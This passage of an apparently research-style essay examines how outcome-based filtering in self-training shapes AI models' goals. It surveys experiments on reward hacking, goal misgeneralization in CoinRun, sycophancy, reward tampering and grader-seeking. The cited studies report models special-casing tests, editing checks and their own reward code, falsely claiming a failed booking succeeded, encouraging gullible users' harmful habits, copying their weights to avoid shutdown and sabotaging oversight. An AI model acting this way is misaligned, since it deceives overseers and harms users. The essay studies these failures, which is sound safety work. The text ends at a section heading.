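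In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model a filter that changes over time. People who see a lot of a model's output may come to like it, so the paper assumes that users' preferences move slightly towards the model's average output after each round. If the model trains only on curated outputs, any output can become a stable end point, provided that no other output has the same features. An output that starts far enough ahead in both what the model produces and what users prefer goes on to dominate. This complicates the idea that whoever sets the filter decides the direction of training, because the users who do the filtering have partly learned their preferences from the model.

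The proof covers only outputs that already make up more than three quarters of what the model produces. In experiments that went beyond this case, an image generator whose users initially preferred airplanes went from about 10% airplanes to over 95% in twenty rounds, and one whose users initially preferred cats ended up producing cats. But preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so these runs look much like Ferbach's fixed filter with two different settings. They are better evidence that initial preferences determine the outcome than that shifts in preferences do.

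Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the system reaches the same end point from any start. In the experiment, a training set with 90% real photographs kept the classes close to equal under either initial preference. The proof requires far more reference data than this. With the experiment's settings, curated images would have to make up less than one ten-billionth of the training set. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case, so the theorem shows that a safe proportion exists but does not give a useful estimate of it.

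They also design the reference data, which a developer can control even without controlling what users approve of. In one test, the aim was to keep each of four classes at 8% of output or more while users preferred airplanes. A reference set weighted towards those classes achieved this with curated images making up 67% of the training data. An evenly balanced reference set failed for all four classes at 50% curated images. It succeeded at 20%, but cost about one and a half times as much as the weighted set.

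## From selected behaviour to selected goals

The formulas for repeated filtering apply to any feature of a trace that changes its chance of passing. To use them on special-casing, an experimenter can read the code and count. Goals are harder to count, because the same code can serve different goals. The claim that filtering shapes a model's goals therefore needs an argument as well as arithmetic, and the argument has four premises:

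1. A success filter judges the trace, whatever inside the model produced it.
2. Fine-tuning on the kept traces strengthens whatever inside the model produced them.
3. What training strengthens carries over to situations outside the training set.
4. Some of what carries over amounts to a goal.

If all four hold, filtering by outcome can create or strengthen goals, and whoever sets the filter has some influence over which.

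### The same traces can come from different goals

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. An answer key checks final answers, and unit tests run the finished code. A filter that also checks the written reasoning still checks part of the trace. The exception would be a filter that measured activity inside the network. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) calls this white-box selection and cautions that such measurements may not be robust enough to shape a model's motivations much.

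But premise 1 also limits the argument. If two models write identical traces for different reasons, their traces pass equally often, so the filter favours neither.

Five traces passed in the median exercise. Four contained a correct function, and one special-cased the three tests. Any of three quite different models could have written all five. The first has the goal of producing a function that computes medians, and it wrote the special-cased version because it took the three tests to be the whole specification. The second has the goal of passing the tests, and usually the simplest way to do that is to write a correct function. The third has no single goal, only a set of habits. Given the word "median", it writes code that sorts the list and takes the middle value, and given visible tests, it sometimes copies the expected results into its code.

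Bayes' rule shows how little the traces settle. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ about the model,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid \text{traces})}{P(H_2 \mid \text{traces})} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{traces} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{traces} \mid H_2)}$$

Suppose a model with the goal of passing tests would special-case in 20% of its passing traces, and a model with the goal of writing a working function would do so in 1%, because it misread the task. The five traces then favour the test-passing goal over the working-function goal by about 8.5 to 1. If the bundle of habits also produces special-casing in 20% of passing traces, the last ratio, between the test-passing goal and the habits, is exactly one, and five thousand more traces like these would not change it. The choice between those two hypotheses then depends entirely on how plausible each was beforehand.

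Only new situations pull the three apart.

| Situation | Goal: a working function | Goal: passing the tests | Habits, no single goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visible test expects the wrong median | Writes a correct function and fails that test | Returns the wrong number for that list | Depends on which habit the prompt triggers |
| The model can edit the test file | Leaves the file alone | May rewrite the tests | Leaves the file alone, since no kept trace edited one |
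| A user wants a median function and there are no tests | Writes a correct function | Hard to predict | Writes its usual function |
| The numbers arrive in a format the model has never met | Looks for a way to compute the median | Looks for a way to pass the tests | Often fails |

The behaviour in the third row is hard to predict because what the model aims for is missing. Mallen and Shlegeris consider this case ambiguous, and suggest that a reward-seeking model may act as though it could still be in training.

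A filter can select between goals only if those goals lead to different verdicts on some training problems. For example, if a test is wrong, the filter would keep traces that return the wrong number and discard traces with a correct function. Mallen and Shlegeris make this point about a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. An agent that aims to pass only the correct tests scores lower than one that also passes the erroneous tests. Even then, training might change the agent's beliefs rather than its goal, so that it comes to believe the developers wanted hardcoded answers. The developers could distinguish a changed belief from a changed goal by convincing the agent that they do not want hardcoded answers and seeing whether it stops producing them.

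A model aware of the filter could also pass it for reasons of its own.

When several motivations would score equally well, Mallen and Shlegeris think that which one a model learns depends on "implicit priors", their term for all influences other than selection. Pretraining makes some behaviours much more likely than others. A single general goal may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of habits, but habits are faster to execute than reasoning from a goal. Mallen and Shlegeris also think that many current models finish reinforcement learning without ever trying hacks that would have earned reward. So when goals tie, the starting model and the learning algorithm determine the outcome, and the filter's author can influence it only by changing the problems.

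### What fine-tuning strengthens

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) uses a version of premise 2 to argue that a model trained with reward need not seek reward. The essay is about policy-gradient reinforcement learning, but the argument should also apply to filtered self-training, with passing the filter in place of reward, because imitating fresh successes moves the parameters in the same direction as a policy-gradient update.

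In Turner's example, a person presses a button that delivers reward whenever an agent puts trash in a trash can. The agent's network is processing trash and cans at those moments, so the reward strengthens responses such as grabbing trash that comes into view. It does not strengthen any thought about the button, because the agent had none. If the agent later works out what the button does, it still has no reason to press it, since its decisions aim at getting trash put away. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into the agent. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward to a completed task when it can have only one, and he does not expect reward to become a trained agent's main aim.

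Turner considers whether an early agent could think "putting trash away leads to reward" and have that thought strengthened. Turner answers that if the room is blue, the agent could equally think "putting trash away leads to a blue wall", and that nobody worries about agents that seek blue walls.

The comparison works less well for a language model, which has read about rewards, graders and unit tests during pretraining. Such a model can write "the tests only check three lists" in the first round, and if that reasoning helps traces pass, filtering makes it more common. Turner noted in the essay that he had not analysed pretrained models, and he has since become less sceptical of reward-seeking for this reason. There is some evidence that current models reason this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined two checkpoints,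 or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In tests aimed at this behaviour, the checkpoints wrote about what their grader would reward in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Both checkpoints had already had some of this training, so the figure does not show how much of the reasoning came from pretraining.

Premise 2 has a more technical weakness. Turner's essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that preceded it. In November 2022 he added that this is not true of policy-gradient methods in general, and that it is safer to describe reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain situations. *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action*, a later forum comment, responds to an experiment in which training only on honest code still made a model special-case tests more often. It gives a reason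 to distinguish the two descriptions, since training pushes the parameters towards whatever most easily makes the same tokens more likely, and this may be a different computation from the one that first produced them. The commenter is fairly confident that the reasoning a model writes down affects how it generalises, and somewhat less confident that the hidden cause of that writing does.

STaR's hints, which Zelikman and colleagues deleted before training, illustrate the difference. The computation that first produced a hinted justification used the answer in the prompt. That computation can't work without the hint, so training has to find another way to produce the same words, perhaps through better knowledge of the subject and perhaps through patterns in which options are usually marked correct. The Hex network had the same problem on a larger scale, since it had to reproduce a tree search's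 moves without searching.

In self-training without hints, the prompt is the same when the model writes a trace and when it trains on it. The computation that produced the trace is therefore still active during training, and strengthening it slightly will probably often be the easiest way to make the trace more likely. So premise 2 holds as a tendency, and it holds better the less the developer changes between sampling and training.

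### Whether selection favours the pursuit of success

Turner argues that even if individual updates add up to selection for high reward, the final policy need not pursue high reward. Evolution selected humans for their number of descendants, yet humans do not generally try to maximise it. Selection for reward also selects equally strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal square, and that square is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, a filter with thorough hidden tests selects for both passing tests and writing correct functions, without favouring the former.

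Mallen and Shlegeris give a better argument for the selection view, based on what happens when a model meets new kinds of task. They hold that a pattern of computation gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes that pattern to be selected. On familiar tasks, a bundle of habits can score as well as a general pursuit of reward. But if a developer who has been training a model on programming exercises with unit tests adds essays scored by a reward model, the old habits are of little use. A model that can work out what the new scorer favours, and is disposed to act on it, succeeds at once, and training strengthens that general disposition. The same happens with each new kind of task. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with pretraining, where a network learns general patterns because they help with many texts, while a memorised passage helps with only one.

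They also give the main reason for doubt, which is that developers may use only a handful of scoring methods, in which case a model could succeed with one habit for each. On that reasoning, self-training on a single dataset with a single answer key does little to push a model towards pursuing success in general, while a pipeline that keeps adding new tasks with new kinds of filter does more. Either way, a filter can select this general disposition only if some traces show it.

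The order of events may matter too. Mallen and Shlegeris find it somewhat plausible that an agent caught and penalised for a hack early on never tries it again, even though a subtler version would have earned more reward. They say their model would predict poorly in that case. Outcome-filtered self-training has no penalties, but it can produce a similar result when a rare hack fails in an early round and drops out of the samples.

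### A correct reward can leave the goal open

If premise 3 is true, it matters exactly what carries over. Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else was worth any, so the reward matched what the designers wanted. In every training level, however, the coin lay at the far right, beside a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

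The agent's skill had generalised, and so had its tendency to go right, which had earned full reward throughout training. To check whether the agent was aiming for the end wall rather than just going right, the experimenters made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it in all 114 cases. But its critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. So the agent had learned two different stand-ins for the coin, going right in the part that chose its moves and the end wall in the critic.

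The agent's score alone might not have been enough to show this. In a later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same kind of levels collected randomly placed coins 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Without the baseline, that score could look like partial success, but the trained agent kept running past coins it could have taken. The small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava.

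Changing the levels without changing the reward largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make the agent pursue coins anywhere. In this game, the placement of the coins influenced what the agent pursued more than the choice of reward did.

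These experiments used reinforcement learning on agents that learned the game from its screen images, not filtered imitation, but the reason for the failure would carry over. If the experimenters had kept only the episodes in which the agent got the coin and trained it to imitate them, every kept episode would also have ended at the far right. The experiments don't show whether a language model would learn the intended goal or one that coincides with it in training. Pretraining gives a language model many associations that the CoinRun agent lacked, and these could push it either way.

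### What would justify calling it a goal

People use the word "goal" in more than one sense, and premise 4 is trivial in some of them. The essay *Two notions of a goal* separates target states from success metrics. The pass mark of a filter is a success metric, so in that sense all filtered training has a goal. Premise 4 concerns target states, the outcomes that a trained model acts to bring about. Mallen and Shlegeris's term "motivation" is also broad. It covers a tendency to close every bracket opened in code, and they point out that any behaviour can be described as a collection of such motivations. They use the term to predict behaviour and make no claim about mechanisms inside the network.

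Langosco and colleagues offer a stricter test, which asks whether goals explain the agent's behaviour better than a fixed set of responses does. For a path $\tau$ that the agent takes, they compare

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first sum runs over possible goals $R$ and measures how likely an agent pursuing each one would be to take that path. The second does the same for "devices" $d$, which are policies that merely map situations to actions. The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each goal or device was beforehand. If the first sum is larger on average in new situations, the policy counts as goal-directed. In a small grid world, the probability of being an agent was 99.99% for a policy that kept going to the old location of a moved target, and about 7% for one that had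 memorised a single route and got stuck when its starting point moved. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger settings and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define, so nobody can simply run this test on a language model that writes code.

The distinction still matters in practice. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a more capable model with a coherent aim of getting reward would have reason to find new ways of getting it, including ways that nobody had seen in training. A model that reward-hacks out of a set of trained habits is unlikely to pursue such strategies.

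Højmark and colleagues designed a test for language models that changes what the model believes and leaves the task alone. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learns that the grader rewards some feature $f$ while the developer wants its opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. They then measure how far behaviour follows the grader:

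$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer wants } f)$$

The conflict between the grader and the developer matters because it helps separate possible reasons for the model's behaviour. If the documents mentioned only a grader that favoured a certain coding style, the model might adopt the style because it assumed users liked it too, or simply because the documents mentioned it so often.

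In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then cannot finish the job without it. A late o3 checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. On tests of coding style, the grader gap also tended to grow over the training run, while gaps between other authorities stayed fairly flat. The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), checks the method on three models that Højmark and colleagues trained to please the user, the grader or the developer. On a set of short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

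A habit tied to visible tests would not explain the difference between 87% and 9%, since the task was the same in both cases and only the belief differed. That difference is much closer to evidence of a goal than a count of reward hacks. As Højmark and colleagues note, a model can reward-hack out of a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any reasoning about reward. Their measure does not show whether the model values the grader's approval for itself or as a means to something else. The result also concerns reinforcement learning, and filtered imitation may not have the same effect.

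Before saying that the model from the median exercise has a goal, an experimenter would want to see it pass the tests by a method that no kept trace contained, such as editing the test file. The model should also drop a familiar trick once it learns that the trick no longer works, even if the prompt looks the same, and it should give up something else it usually does, such as following the user's instructions, when that gets in the way of passing. To attribute the goal to the filter, the experimenter would also have to show that the behaviour disappears when only the filter changes. If the model only special-cases more often where it can read the tests, it has a disposition, and that evidence is no reason to call it a goal.

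## Experiments with filters that reward hacking can pass

Experimenters can test whether a filter shapes more than a model's skill by using a bad filter on purpose. If they score a known fault as success, they know in advance which habit filtering should strengthen, and they can look for that habit on tasks where they used no filter.

### Training on four kinds of hack and testing on four others

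In the most direct early test, from 2024, researchers built eight sets of simple multiple-choice tasks in which the highest-scoring answer was dishonest, unhelpful or harmful. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets and kept the other four, which involved more serious misconduct, for testing.

| Collection | Used for | Situation | Answer that scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: opinion | Training | A person gives an opinion on politics or language research and asks for the model's view | Agreeing |
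| Sycophancy: fact | Training | A person with a mistaken belief asks a factual question about it | Confirming the mistake |
| Theory of mind mirroring | Training | A person asks about an event that they did not see | What the person wrongly believes |
| Revealing score | Training | The prompt lists the points a grader will give each answer | The answer with the most points |
| World affecting: approval | Testing | One action is ethical, and the other is unethical but wins a human's approval | The unethical action |
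| World affecting: reward | Testing | One action is ethical, and the other is unethical but earns the model a reward | The unethical action |
| Code selection | Testing | One function is correct, and the other only matches three tests, one of which is wrong | The function that matches the tests |
| Email assistant | Testing | An assistant sorts its user's emails, including a complaint about the assistant | Telling the user to ignore the complaint |

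Before the main training, the experimenters fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 examples to make it reason in a scratchpad before answering. They also intended this step to bring the model closer to one trained only to be helpful, without the usual safety training. The score was based only on the answer, not the scratchpad.

They then ran 15 rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the model wrote five responses to each of 100 prompts from each training collection, and the experimenters fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The whole run used 6,000 training examples.

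Picking the best of five responses is a strong filter when only hacks score. If a model hacks in 20% of its responses, a set of five contains at least one hack 67% of the time, so a perfect imitator of the picked responses would hack 67% of the time. A second round would raise this to 99.6%. That a model learns the hacks it trains on is therefore unsurprising, and the results on the other four collections are more interesting.

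On tasks outside the training set, the model reward-hacked 2.6 times as often on average after training as before. The increase varied widely by task, from one percentage point on the email assistant to 19 on code selection, with the two "world affecting" collections in between.

### Reasoning about the grader

GPT-4 Turbo labeled samples of the model's reasoning from before and after training. It checked whether the model took the beliefs of its conversational partner or grader into account when choosing a response, and whether the model considered how its response would be evaluated. Both became more common after training.

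This suggested that filtering on a hackable task strengthens whatever reasoning leads to the hack, and that training on several such tasks gives the most strength to reasoning that works on all of them. The model would then use that shared reasoning on new tasks, where it leads to new hacks. For example, asking "What does this person want to hear?" helps a model score well in both sycophancy collections and in theory of mind mirroring, whereas knowing a particular person's view on logic or peanuts helps with only one prompt. Mallen and Shlegeris's argument that varied scoring methods favour a general pursuit of reward has the same structure.

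In a more recent survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that a model trained on harmless-looking shortcuts can learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this is what transfers.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. Reasoning and hacking were both higher after training than before, but the experimenters did not block the reasoning to see whether the hacking stopped. The prompts may also have encouraged the hacking, since they told the model that its scratchpad was hidden from the "preference model and human".

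Some of the trained model's responses fit the explanation poorly. In a hospital scheduling task, the model chose to rush a surgery dangerously because its stated goal was to minimise waiting times, and it did not mention reward. In an email task, it decided that a complaint about the assistant's misleading replies was not urgent. In a code selection task, it picked the special-cased function because, according to the prompt, only the tests would count. All three could be cases of following instructions too literally or of poor judgement. Code selection showed the largest increase, and it is also the collection where the flawed criterion is most explicit in the prompt.

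Multiple-choice tasks make it hard to tell why a model hacks. A model can pick the scoring answer for a bad reason, for no particular reason, or because it misunderstood, and the hacking rate goes up in each case. The experimenters acknowledged that their hacks were easy enough for a model to find without trying to misbehave. They had built some harder hacks, but GPT-3.5 Turbo could not carry them out.

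### The same model with and without the filter

In the main run, the experimenters compared the trained model with its starting point but not with a copy trained for 15 rounds on unfiltered responses. This control matters because reward hacking increased in most settings when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples written by a GPT-4 that they had told to be helpful, honest and harmless. They suggested that almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and that the model may also have become better at understanding this type of question.

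A smaller experiment in the same project did include the right control. The experimenters collected GPT-3.5 Turbo's own responses to the sycophancy prompts about opinions and made two training sets of 500 responses each, one with only responses that agreed with the person asking and one with an unfiltered sample. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.

The copy trained on filtered responses scored higher on the flawed measures for every collection except code selection and the email assistant. On matching tasks where the honest answer scored highest, it did worse than both the other copy and the original model. The same model wrote both training sets in response to the same kind of prompt, so the filter is the most plausible cause of the difference. The experiment is also fairer than the main run, because a model can agree with someone honestly. However, it is limited because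 it ran for only one round and the effect did not spread to the two collections least like sycophancy.

In some cases this copy reward-hacked more than models trained on responses with explicit reasoning about how to please people. The experimenters suspected that a safety-trained model learns a hack more easily when it does not have to state what it is doing. If so, hacking can spread with or without written reasoning about the grader.

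### Giving the filter more to choose from

The way a developer produces samples partly determines what a filter can select. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with a sequence of five tasks adapted from earlier work by Denison and colleagues. The first two tasks involve agreeing with a user's philosophical views and overrating a user's bad poems. The next two involve misreporting whether someone completed a checklist. In the last task, which they used only for testing, the model can tamper with the code that computes its own reward.

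They compared two ways of producing samples. In one, the model got a single attempt at each task. In the other, the model saw its score after a failed attempt, wrote a reflection on how to do better and tried again, up to five times. Attempts that reached the score threshold entered the training set. They trained one round per task, each time starting from the previous task's model, and tested the resulting models with single attempts and no reflection.

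Reflection greatly changed the model's outputs, even before any training. On one version of the checklist task, GPT-4o mini never gamed the score in about 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of its sequences of attempts with reflection. More capable models went from just above 0% to as much as 97%. A developer who filtered GPT-4o mini's single attempts would have found no examples of gaming to train on, but allowing reflection would have produced a small, steady supply.

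Reflection also uses more output tokens. McKee-Reid and colleagues gave both methods the same token budget for each task, 2.2 million in total, and reflection used up part of it. They stopped a run if a task yielded fewer than ten training examples. The table shows how many examples each of the three runs produced.

| Task | Single attempts | Attempts with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a user's philosophy | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
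| Overrating a user's poems | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| Misreporting a checklist that contains a warning | too few, too few, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| Misreporting a checklist without the warning | not reached, not reached, 342 | 78, 144, not reached |

On the first task, where gaming is easy to find, single attempts produced over three times as many examples as reflection for the same budget. On the third task, where gaming is hard to find, single attempts kept training going in only one of three runs, compared with two for reflection.

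In the one successful run with single attempts, the model produced 342 successes on the fourth task after training on just 19 examples of the third. The two tasks are almost identical, so this is not evidence of broad generalisation. But the three runs differed only in the random seed, which shows how much can depend on whether a few examples of a rare behaviour turn up early.

In two of the three runs with reflection, the trained model sometimes tampered with its own reward in the final test. This never happened in the runs with single attempts. However, only one run with single attempts and two with reflection completed all the training, and tampering was very rare even then. McKee-Reid and colleagues claim only that reflection "may" increase the tendency to learn gaming. They used one model and default training settings, and the two methods trained on different numbers of examples.

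Their measure also counts some behaviour that looks more like confusion than deceit. In some transcripts the model planned to deceive the user, but in others it tried to finish the remaining checklist items even though, according to the prompt, it was too late to do so.

### Imitating hacks that another model wrote

Experimenters can avoid the problem of reward hacks being rare by supplying the hacks themselves. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned four models on 1,073 short conversations written by GPT-4o. In each one, a user asks for something like a poem, an email or a simple function, and says how they will judge it, for example by whether it contains polite phrases or passes a few tests. The response does well on that measure but is otherwise poor. The conversations cover 35 kinds of low-stakes task, and another copy of GPT-4o removed any with harmful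 or dishonest responses.

The four models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and two sizes of Qwen3, an openly available model. After training, they exploited measures they had not seen before. Given a choice of graders, they tended to choose less knowledgeable ones. When asked to write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave the maximum score.

In one test, a model played chess against a program on a computer that it could control. The trained model tried to cheat in 94% of games, even without a prompt to do so. But when the prompt explicitly told the model to cheat, training lowered its success rate from 27% to 8%. A control model trained on ordinary conversations had a similar problem, and Taylor and colleagues think that training on single-turn conversations made the models worse at tasks with many steps. Training therefore made the model more willing to hack but less able to do it,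 which is evidence against the view that training on successful outputs only adds skill.

GPT-4.1 also showed emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow fault produced harmful behaviour in unrelated situations. It produced fantasies about dictatorship, and it sometimes tried to copy its own weights when told that it would be shut down. On most questions it gave such responses less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice. Training GPT-4.1 only on the coding tasks did not have this effect, so the variety of hacks seems to matter. The effect persisted when Taylor and colleagues heavily diluted the hacks with ordinary conversations.

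This is good evidence that a habit of hacking can spread, but weaker evidence about filters. Taylor and colleagues chose the training examples, so no filter had to pick hacks over honest attempts. Supplied examples can also teach a model something it would never have produced itself, and Wu and colleagues' analysis implies that such examples have an outsized effect on the update.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 supplied coding responses that hacked their tests, and a version of o3-mini that learned to hack during its own reinforcement learning. The grader in o3-mini's training did not detect the model's changes to the tests, and by the end the model was hacking about 80% of the time. Both models became more misaligned in some respects. Oversight sabotage, for example, increased in the hacking o3-mini and decreased in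 a baseline that had not learned to hack. So supplied data isn't necessary for wider effects, although o3-mini was trained by reinforcement learning, not filtered imitation.

The 2024 project with GPT-3.5 Turbo also fine-tuned the model on examples written by GPT-4, which the experimenters had told to seek approval. This raised hacking on new tasks by a factor of 1.3 to 2.0, compared with 2.6 for expert iteration. The comparison doesn't show that a model's own hacks spread more to new tasks, because the fine-tuning runs used at most 600 examples while expert iteration used 6,000, about half of the fine-tuning prompts offered no opportunity to hack, and the baselines were different.

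### When honest work can also pass

Most of the experiments with flawed filters have a serious weakness: hacking was the only way to pass. Honest traces therefore have a pass rate of zero in the selection formula, so hacks make up 100% of the kept traces after one round, however rare they were at first. McKee-Reid and colleagues say that their training sets necessarily contained only gaming, whereas gaming would probably be a small fraction of realistic training sets. They think the result might still hold because Denison and colleagues obtained similar results with a version of the tasks that partly corrected for this.

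Honest work can usually pass real filters too, so the question is whether hacking becomes more common relative to it. Experimenters still use tasks that are impossible to pass honestly because these reliably produce hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), for example, trains models on 103 coding problems whose tests the experimenters had made incorrect.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that a model can either solve or cheat on. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it submits its solution as code together with the file that checks it. It can pass the check by solving the arithmetic or by tampering with the files. The experimenters can tell exactly which it did, because the arithmetic is easy to verify, but the training signal depends only on the check.

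They first collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution, and about 1.2% of the kept traces, or roughly 190, were hacks. They fine-tuned smaller models on all the kept traces and then gave them reinforcement learning on 4,000 new problems.

The filter failed to remove the hacks, but it barely selected for them. It rejected only 2% or 3% of the traces, so it could not have raised the share of hacks by more than a few hundredths of a percentage point. After fine-tuning, the models hacked at a rate close to zero, as one would expect from imitating a set that is 1.2% hacks.

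Reinforcement learning then amplified the hacking. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96% of its responses after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, although it had not learned to hack from the same reinforcement learning alone. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks before fine-tuning and changed nothing else, hacking stayed near zero.

Other models responded differently to the same treatment. Without fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though hacking would have earned the same reward. With fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever hacked, and the hacking rates of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. The flawed filter made hacking possible, but whether a model learned to hack depended on the starting model. Khalifa and colleagues can only guess why.

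They also varied the proportion of hacks while keeping the training set at 2,000 examples. Llama 3.2 3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time whether hacks made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the set, but it reached that rate sooner when the proportion was higher. Qwen2.5-3B ended up hacking about 19% of the time when hacks made up 5% of the set, and 45% or more of the time at higher proportions.

Since o4-mini wrote the traces, this was not self-training. An experiment closer to self-training reused the prompts from *School of Reward Hacks*. Experimenters had GPT-4.1 mini write fifty responses to each prompt, scored them with a judge model that applied the user's flawed measure, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on the best ones. Honest work could score well, because a good email can also contain polite phrases, but the model still learned to game the measures. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification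 Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, which is mainly about a remedy, reports that flawed training signals also reinforce sycophancy and writing special-case code to pass incorrect tests.

### Approval from a few users

When the filter is user approval, honest work can pass with some users and fail with others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on conversations with simulated users, who rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. Their training method learns from both kinds of feedback. They found similar results in preliminary experiments with a variant of expert iteration.

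In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and users could not see the failure. Here too, honest responses rarely passed the filter, because users tended to give a thumbs down when the model admitted the error. The model therefore learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

In another setting, users discussed a harmful habit with the model, as they might with a therapist. Williams and colleagues made most users independent-minded, so that their feedback favoured good advice, and a minority gullible, so that their feedback favoured encouragement of the habit. The model could use background information about each user to tell the two types apart. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

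So small a minority was enough because the model could distinguish the two kinds of user. The 98% of users who preferred good advice therefore did not affect how it learned to treat the other 2%. The developers chose to train on approval, but the 2% determined the harmful behavior the model learned, which affected only them.

The result also counts against the idea that reward hacking always spreads to other behavior. The model learned a narrow habit tied to a cue and did not become generally manipulative. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were often no worse than before training. This is partly good news for developers, but it also means that such tests can miss the problem.

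### Hard problems and the model's own verdict

A model's grading of its own answers is another flawed filter that correct answers will often pass. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded models for answers that were consistent with their other answers to the same problem. This worked at first, but with prolonged training, accuracy on held-out problems suddenly dropped and the model moved sharply away from its starting point. The reward could not reveal the drop in accuracy, because a model's answers can be perfectly consistent and wrong.

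Training on only the easiest third of the problems prevented the collapse, even after three full passes through the data. The selection formula also predicts this, since a shortcut gains most on hard problems. The match is encouraging, but it isn't a clean test, because the experiment used reinforcement learning and the easy problems differ from the hard ones in ways besides difficulty.

### How far a hack carries

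Experiments have produced conflicting results about which hacks lead to others. In the 2024 project, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on its own sycophantic responses did not make it more likely to choose special-cased code. But in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training on code gaming raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The models, tasks and training methods all differed, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflict. Hacking can also increase when the filter admits no hacks, as in *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, so an increase on new tasks does not by itself show that hacks in the training set caused it.

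Khalifa and colleagues tested for transfer with HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They showed the models up to three tests for each problem and hid the rest. A monitoring model then checked the solutions that passed the visible tests and flagged those that hardcoded the expected results. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the flagged share rose from 3% to 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the arithmetic task. For Qwen3-8B, it stayed at 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning. The monitor's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increases are large.

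Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had passed the arithmetic task almost exclusively by overriding the check, but it passed HumanEval by copying answers from the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models generalised a disposition to exploit the measure rather than just repeating a technique. Because the model's method changed with the situation, this result comes closer to justifying talk of a goal than a count of familiar hacks would. But hardcoding test results is a common trick that the original model already used in 3% of its passing solutions. Using an existing trick more often is a smaller step than inventing a new one, and nobody checked whether the model would abandon the trick once it stopped working.

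## Experiments with filters that accept only correct results

A filter that never accepts a wrong answer or a special-cased function might keep a model from learning to hack, but it still checks only the result. Training on the outputs it accepts could therefore change more than the model's skill. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that models can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. One of their examples is a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of features of the disease.

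### Lucky guesses in the training set

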